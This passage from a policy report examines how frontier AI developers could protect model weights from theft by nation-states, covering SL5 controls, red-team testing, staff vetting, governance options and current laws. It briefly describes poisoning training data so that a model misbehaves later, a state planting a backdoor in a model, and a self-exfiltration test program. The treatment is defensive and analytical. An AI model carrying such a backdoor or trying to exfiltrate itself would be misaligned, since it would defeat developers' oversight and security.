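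Finally, a thief with physical access could attack the chips. Weights are unencrypted inside an AI chip while it computes, even if they are encrypted everywhere else. The overlay requires chips that detect tampering, and suggests that they could erase their secrets in response. Current chips don't offer enough protection. Manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection. Developers have to ask for better features before a manufacturer finalises a design, and they can't comply with the overlay if no manufacturer agrees.

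### What RAND asked for in 2024

RAND's SL5 recommendations include all those for the lower levels and call for much more testing than the overlay does. The outside red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Other testers start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out, while a program placed beside the weights repeatedly attempts to send itself to the internet. At SL5, a dedicated team also searches for zero-days in the developer's systems.

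RAND would also have testers attack each independent layer of security separately. If they got through any layer, the whole system would fail the review, even if the other layers would have stopped them. In ordinary red team exercises, a team stopped by the first layer learns nothing about the second, and testing each layer separately is a good way to address this.

None of the overlay's 43 controls specifically requires a red team, so a developer could meet all of them without an outsider ever having attacked the system as a whole. The omission fits the overlay's focus on work that takes a long time, since a developer can hire testers faster than it can build a secure data centre. Later versions may add the requirement.

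Some of what RAND wanted did not exist in 2024. The main missing piece was a sealed device that would store a model's weights and use them to answer questions, but could not output the weights. RAND thought such devices would be needed to serve customers at SL5. Similar devices already protect the cryptographic keys that secure websites rely on, but RAND knew of none for AI models. Many design questions were open, such as how to copy weights between devices and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing them from the answers.

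The overlay avoids part of this problem by keeping the models off the internet. It calls for several of the same properties in AI chips, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another way to serve customers. The most capable model would give very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside the protected network, and the weaker model would write the full text. Very little data would have to leave the network, though customers would get only part of the stronger model's ability.

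### Whether a list can answer unknown tools

RAND assumes that states have methods that no outside security expert knows about. Nobody can write a control against a specific method they don't know about, so any fixed list at this level seems bound to fail. RAND also warns that a very prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs.

However, some controls limit what attackers can do regardless of how they got in. The backdoor in SolarWinds' updates, for example, could not have received commands on a network with no outside connection. States can reach isolated networks by other means, such as infected portable drives, but these are slower and riskier.

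The limit on outgoing data works in a similar way. Imagine that a state has three unknown methods, each with an independent 20% chance of reaching the weights. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

If copying the weights then takes 120 days, and the defenders have an independent 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has a 30% chance of finishing undetected. The overall chance of theft falls to about 15%. A state that had rehearsed against the defenders' monitoring would do better, but it would still need months to copy the weights because of the limit.

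The overlay allows a way around its own limit, because weight enclaves can still exchange large amounts of data, though only on encrypted drives that someone carries between buildings. One drive could hold the whole model, and the model's security would then depend on the encryption keys and the people carrying the drive.

Controls that rely on recognising an attack are much weaker against unknown methods. Training a model requires large amounts of outside data, and an attacker could hide material in it that makes the model misbehave later. The overlay requires developers to hold this data in a separate area, screen it automatically, and have people review at least some of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". An assessor could confirm that the screening was running even as it let poisoned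 data through.

A fixed list also gives the attacker time to find a way past it. Version 0.1 includes its controls because they take years to put in place, so they will also be the hardest to change if a state succeeds. A developer can rewrite a monitoring rule in an afternoon, but may be stuck with a flawed chip for several years.

### Verification and help from government

Under the overlay, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This arrangement is weaker than the one for US agencies, whose inspectors general are at least independent of the managers they assess. RAND also thought government accreditation was unnecessary, although it wanted developers to consult the government about the full specifications.

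Vetting is harder without the state. Employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US security clearances, and the company would check it against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. For employees at the two highest levels, the company would also conduct interviews and check references. A foreign intelligence service would presumably prepare a planted employee for these checks, and the evidence most likely to expose the plant might be in classified files. The completed forms would also be an attractive target, as OPM's background files were.

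Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation to vet staff adequately. Government cooperation could also give them access to stronger encryption devices certified by the NSA and to a Pentagon programme of trusted chip suppliers.

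RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2024, writing that meeting all its SL5 recommendations would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led that study, has since called for a national sprint towards SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force plans to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

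### The cost to research

The overlay would slow researchers down most inside the weight enclaves. They could not write and run code there interactively, because every program would first have to pass testing and receive a digital signature. Suppose a researcher tries 15 small changes, one after another, which might now take an afternoon. If each change took two hours to approve, the researcher would wait 30 hours, or nearly four working days.

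These rules would also affect some safety research, because researchers who study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour often need direct access to the weights. RAND noted that much of the popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights, which even its SL3 recommendations would not allow.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden by allowing faster work outside the enclaves. In the wider protected network, AI models could write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. Staff could use the network from a shielded office in a city such as San Francisco, but not from home. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the enclaves could exchange large files only by courier. One speculative idea in the draft is to carry drives between sites once a day to keep the copies of the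 model synchronized.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity. Some thought that limits on outgoing data would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do severe harm. A developer could test the effect on research by applying the proposed limit to one team for a month and recording which experiments it delayed. This test would not show whether the limit would stop a state attacker.

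## Proposals for who should check AI developers' security

A developer could adopt the whole SL5 draft and still be the only judge of whether it had done so properly. A regulator, an industry body, a large customer such as the government, or a team of hired reviewers could check instead. Each would have different powers to demand evidence, send in testers and punish failure.

### What went wrong in older industries

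*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines seven US compliance regimes by its own count, though one of its tables lists eight. The regimes cover chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The study also draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though relatively few were current employees of AI developers.

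They concluded that a regime needs four elements, and that firms comply less when any one of them is weak.

| Element | Example of weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | The health regulator had only 60 investigators at one point, for more than a million organisations | Staff numbers fell as reported breaches and complaints rose |
| Security requirements | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for over a decade | Some plants found it no longer relevant |
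| Verification | The Pentagon let contractors vouch for themselves | Audits in 2019 found missing two-factor logins and poorly protected data |
| Enforcement | An electricity industry group could not compel utilities to follow its standards | Some did not fully follow them, and Congress gave the group enforcement powers in 2005 |

Even outside checks can be poor. Some scanners used to certify companies under the payment card standard did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

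These examples show fairly convincingly that firms often break rules when nobody checks, but they provide much less evidence about whether firms that follow the rules can keep out a state. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes gave the best protection because they had so little public data on security performance.

A regime can also disappear or stall. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical plant rules expire in 2023. After the 2019 audits, the Pentagon decided that many contractors would need outside assessments. But in July 2026, the year after the RAND study came out, it suspended the phase of its CMMC certification scheme that would have introduced them.

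### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues then set out four ways to govern AI developers' security and rated each one. The ratings are judgements about designs that nobody has tried.

| Option | Who would run it | Main checks | Security | Compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, inspections and independent government penetration tests | High | High | High |
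| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the government's cloud approval programme | Outside audits and scans for flaws | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Outside audits and scans for flaws | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody; developers choose their own practices | Government testers could help developers that asked | Low | Low | Low |

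Only the first option includes independent government attack tests. It is rated best for security and compliance and worst for burden. The second would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government, and the third would depend on companies being willing to publicise one another's failures.

Under the first option, a developer that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would fall into the highest tier. It would register the model and submit a security plan to the institute for approval. Red teams from the NSA or CISA could then attack its systems. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the institute a risk report every quarter.

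If inspectors found a critical failure, the developer might have 30 days to fix it. After that, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. At that rate, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would reach its $200 million cap 38 days after the first fine. Further delay would not increase the fine, so the institute's power to suspend training or deployment would probably matter more to a rich company.

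The study describes this option as a defence against nation-state threats, but it bases the strictest standards on RAND's SL3 and SL4, so a developer could comply fully and still be unprepared for a top-priority state operation. The tiers also depend on training compute, which is easy to measure but would put an unusually efficient model in too low a tier.

Much of this regime does not exist yet. Its basic controls would draw on NIST standards for AI security that were unfinished when the study came out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, which specified the parts that would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and the institutions that would assess developers. Until those institutions exist, a law could require little more than documents from developers.

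### What the law already requires

Current rules on the security of model weights rely mainly on disclosure.

| Measure | Specific controls | Attack tests | Argument | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, or equivalents | Yes | Partly | Mainly to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Public |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | Public, plus reports to the state |
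| Federal measures of 2026 | None made public | Tests of models | None made public | Terms not public |

The EU published its code in July 2025 to give developers a voluntary way to show they comply with its AI Act. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security state which attackers their protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any others the developer expects. Signatories then follow a list of security measures, including red team exercises, or explain how alternatives achieve the same goals. They also give the regulator their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. The code therefore comes closer than the other proposals to combining a baseline, attack tests and an argument, although developers still have much freedom to decide whether to plan for attacks by states.

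California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and to update the description at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York has a similar law. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

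The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers with revenue above $500 million to follow their published plans and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. A company that claimed to require two people to approve access to its weights, and knew that it didn't, would break the law. But a company could comply by publishing and following a plan that would stop only amateurs. It could also remove details from the published plan for security reasons, if it described the kind of details it had removed and kept the full version for five years.

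Both laws also have a gap in incident reporting. New York counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California defines such incidents similarly, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A foreign intelligence service that successfully copied a model would probably use it quietly for its own research. Nobody would be hurt, at least at first, so the developer could discover the theft and have no duty under this definition to tell the state.

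New York may tighten its rules. The state's financial regulator will enforce the law through a new office funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The regulator has broad power to write further rules and can draw on almost a decade of overseeing financial firms' cybersecurity.

Federal policy is harder to assess. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies, not developers, to protect leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The NSA also plays a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but testing what a model can do does not show whether someone can steal it. The administration had not published the programme's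 framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Making developers argue their case

Another approach is to make the developer argue that particular attackers would fail, and then pay outsiders to find flaws in the argument. Britain has required something similar of offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The US chemical plant rules were a weaker version that set 18 security goals and required each high-risk plant to write a plan for meeting them. A laboratory on an open university campus, for example, could control access to one building instead of fencing the whole campus.

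Suppose an AI developer claims that a standard operation by a leading state would have less than a 10% chance of copying its weights this year. It might support the claim like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Estimate | Doubt the developer admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are only on isolated servers | Software checks every recorded machine daily | Treated as true | Some machines may be missing from the records |
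| A remote attacker reaches those servers | Testers with an ordinary employee's account did so in four of ten attempts | 40% | The testers had no zero-days |
| The attacker then copies the weights out | Defenders stopped nine of ten attempts to copy a dummy file | 10% | Ten attempts is a small number |
| A recruited employee steals the weights | Two-person approval and staff vetting | 2% | Nobody tested real bribery |
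| A compromised supplier provides a way in | Inspections and limits on outgoing data | 2% | This is mostly judgement |

The remote route has a 4% chance of success (40% of 10%). If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 7.8%.

The claim appears to hold, but an outside reviewer could challenge it on several points. If the true chance of copying the file out were 25%, the defenders would still stop at least nine of ten attempts about 24% of the time. Using 25% raises the total to about 13.6%, or to about 23% if a state with zero-days also had an 80% chance of reaching the servers. If the reviewer found a forgotten copy of the weights on a research machine, the calculation would no longer hold, because the attacker could avoid the isolated servers.

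The developer would then have to improve its defences, gather better evidence or withdraw the claim. If the defenders stopped 29 of 30 attempts, for example, a true failure rate of 25% would be very hard to believe, because at that rate they would do this well only about one time in 500.

The argument in this example shows how the controls and tests relate to the risk that the owner cares about, and which parts are guesses. An auditor might instead have ticked off every control, and a red team might have reported only that it got in. Reviewing the argument might also reveal omissions that a baseline misses. For example, if Microsoft had needed to argue that nobody could forge a login token, a reviewer could have asked for a list of every key that could sign one, including old keys for consumer accounts.

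But the percentages can make guesswork look like measurement. Writing the estimate for suppliers as 2% doesn't make it more reliable, and a developer that wanted to pass could choose 1%. Reviewers also need to inspect the company itself, because they can't find a forgotten copy of the weights by reading the argument. And somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable, given that a 7.8% chance every year adds up to about 56% over ten years.

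### What governments could add

Commercial testers and private vetting can't fill every gap in such an argument, and Nevo wants the US government to lead a two- to three-year security effort. The government would share the NSA's methods for finding software flaws, improve staff vetting and warn developers about foreign plots. Government red teams would require developers to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

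The most expensive part would be a set of data centres built to SL5. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It would start with small prototypes that could run models but not train them. The prototypes could also protect a model found, after training, to be dangerous if stolen.

The full data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than ten times the budget RAND assumes for a top-priority state attack. Nevo responds partly by proposing that the country develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them all. This seems sensible for equipment that takes years to design, but the tools won't prevent theft until they are installed.

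Nevo also gives a good reason not to leave the decision to companies. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer in peacetime. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat developers' security as its own national security responsibility, not as a private business decision.

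Other proposals are more modest. IAPS's *After Mythos* suggests a small trial of secure systems for running models, and voluntary help from the NSA in detecting threats. In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed government hazard levels for AI and independent examiners stationed inside developers, as they are at large banks. An examiner on site every week could notice an exception to a control that an annual visitor would miss, though working alongside staff may make the examiner less critical of them.

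The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices, and that officials should strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones. The Forum's six members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already have a voluntary agreement to share information about threats. Companies want to know when such sharing might break competition law, and whether the government might have to publish what they tell it. Clear answers would cost very little, but sharing warnings does not show whether the companies that receive them act on them.

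### Cost and small developers

Strict rules could protect large companies from spies, but could also make it harder for smaller companies to compete with them. Many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already say the security rules for defence contractors are a serious barrier to defence work. An AI start-up with no security department would find it hard to write a detailed argument about state attackers, let alone test it.

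Exempting small developers from security rules would help them but create an obvious target. New York requires developers to publish a security plan only if their revenue is high enough, so a young company with little revenue and an extremely capable model would be exempt. A foreign government would probably rather steal from that company than from a rival with a thousand security staff. It makes more sense to base the rules on how valuable the model is to a thief, and to have the government pay for some of the testing when a small company can't afford it.

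The few companies that build the most capable models can afford a great deal of security. Slower research probably matters more to them than the expense, and they may accept the delay more readily if their competitors face the same rules.

### Secrecy and government leverage

Publishing a report on a developer's weaknesses would help attackers, but if the report is secret, the public has to trust the people who wrote it. Britain's financial regulators deal with this by publishing summaries of their attack tests that don't name the firms. This works less well for AI because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one a finding was about.

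In the United States, the secrecy already covers the rules themselves. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described safety measures that the White House was working out with companies in secret, and lawmakers' complaints that the strategy was "ad-hoc". The government can keep test results secret and still publish what it tests, who does the testing and how a company can appeal. Companies need this information to know what they must prove, and voters need it to judge whether the government is asking for enough.

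Developers also have reason to worry about how officials would use their power. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the NSA's pressure on developers to "a secret regulatory regime".

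Government attack tests would increase that leverage. The testers would learn how to break into a company that the same government might want to pressure, and the NSA's work includes breaking into networks. Under RAND's first option, a five-member board would oversee major enforcement decisions. This is a partial safeguard, because the president would appoint the members with the Senate's approval. Congress could also require the testers to remove any access they gain, and let a court review any order to shut a model down.

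### How an argument could become a checklist

Requiring companies to argue their case doesn't guarantee that anyone will think hard about it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers that caused the fire.

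The same could easily happen to AI developers. A regulator would probably publish a sample argument to help companies write their own. Consultants would turn it into a template, and reviewers would learn to look for the expected headings. Developers would then have longer documents than the old security plans, but perhaps no better protection.

A few rules would make this less likely. Each argument could state in advance which discoveries would make the developer withdraw it, such as an unrecorded copy of the weights or a dummy file that left the network unnoticed. Someone other than the developer could choose the reviewers, who could earn more for finding a serious flaw than for approving the argument. The regulator could track how often reviews lead to changes. Reviewers who approve ten arguments in a row without changes are probably not scrutinizing them very hard.
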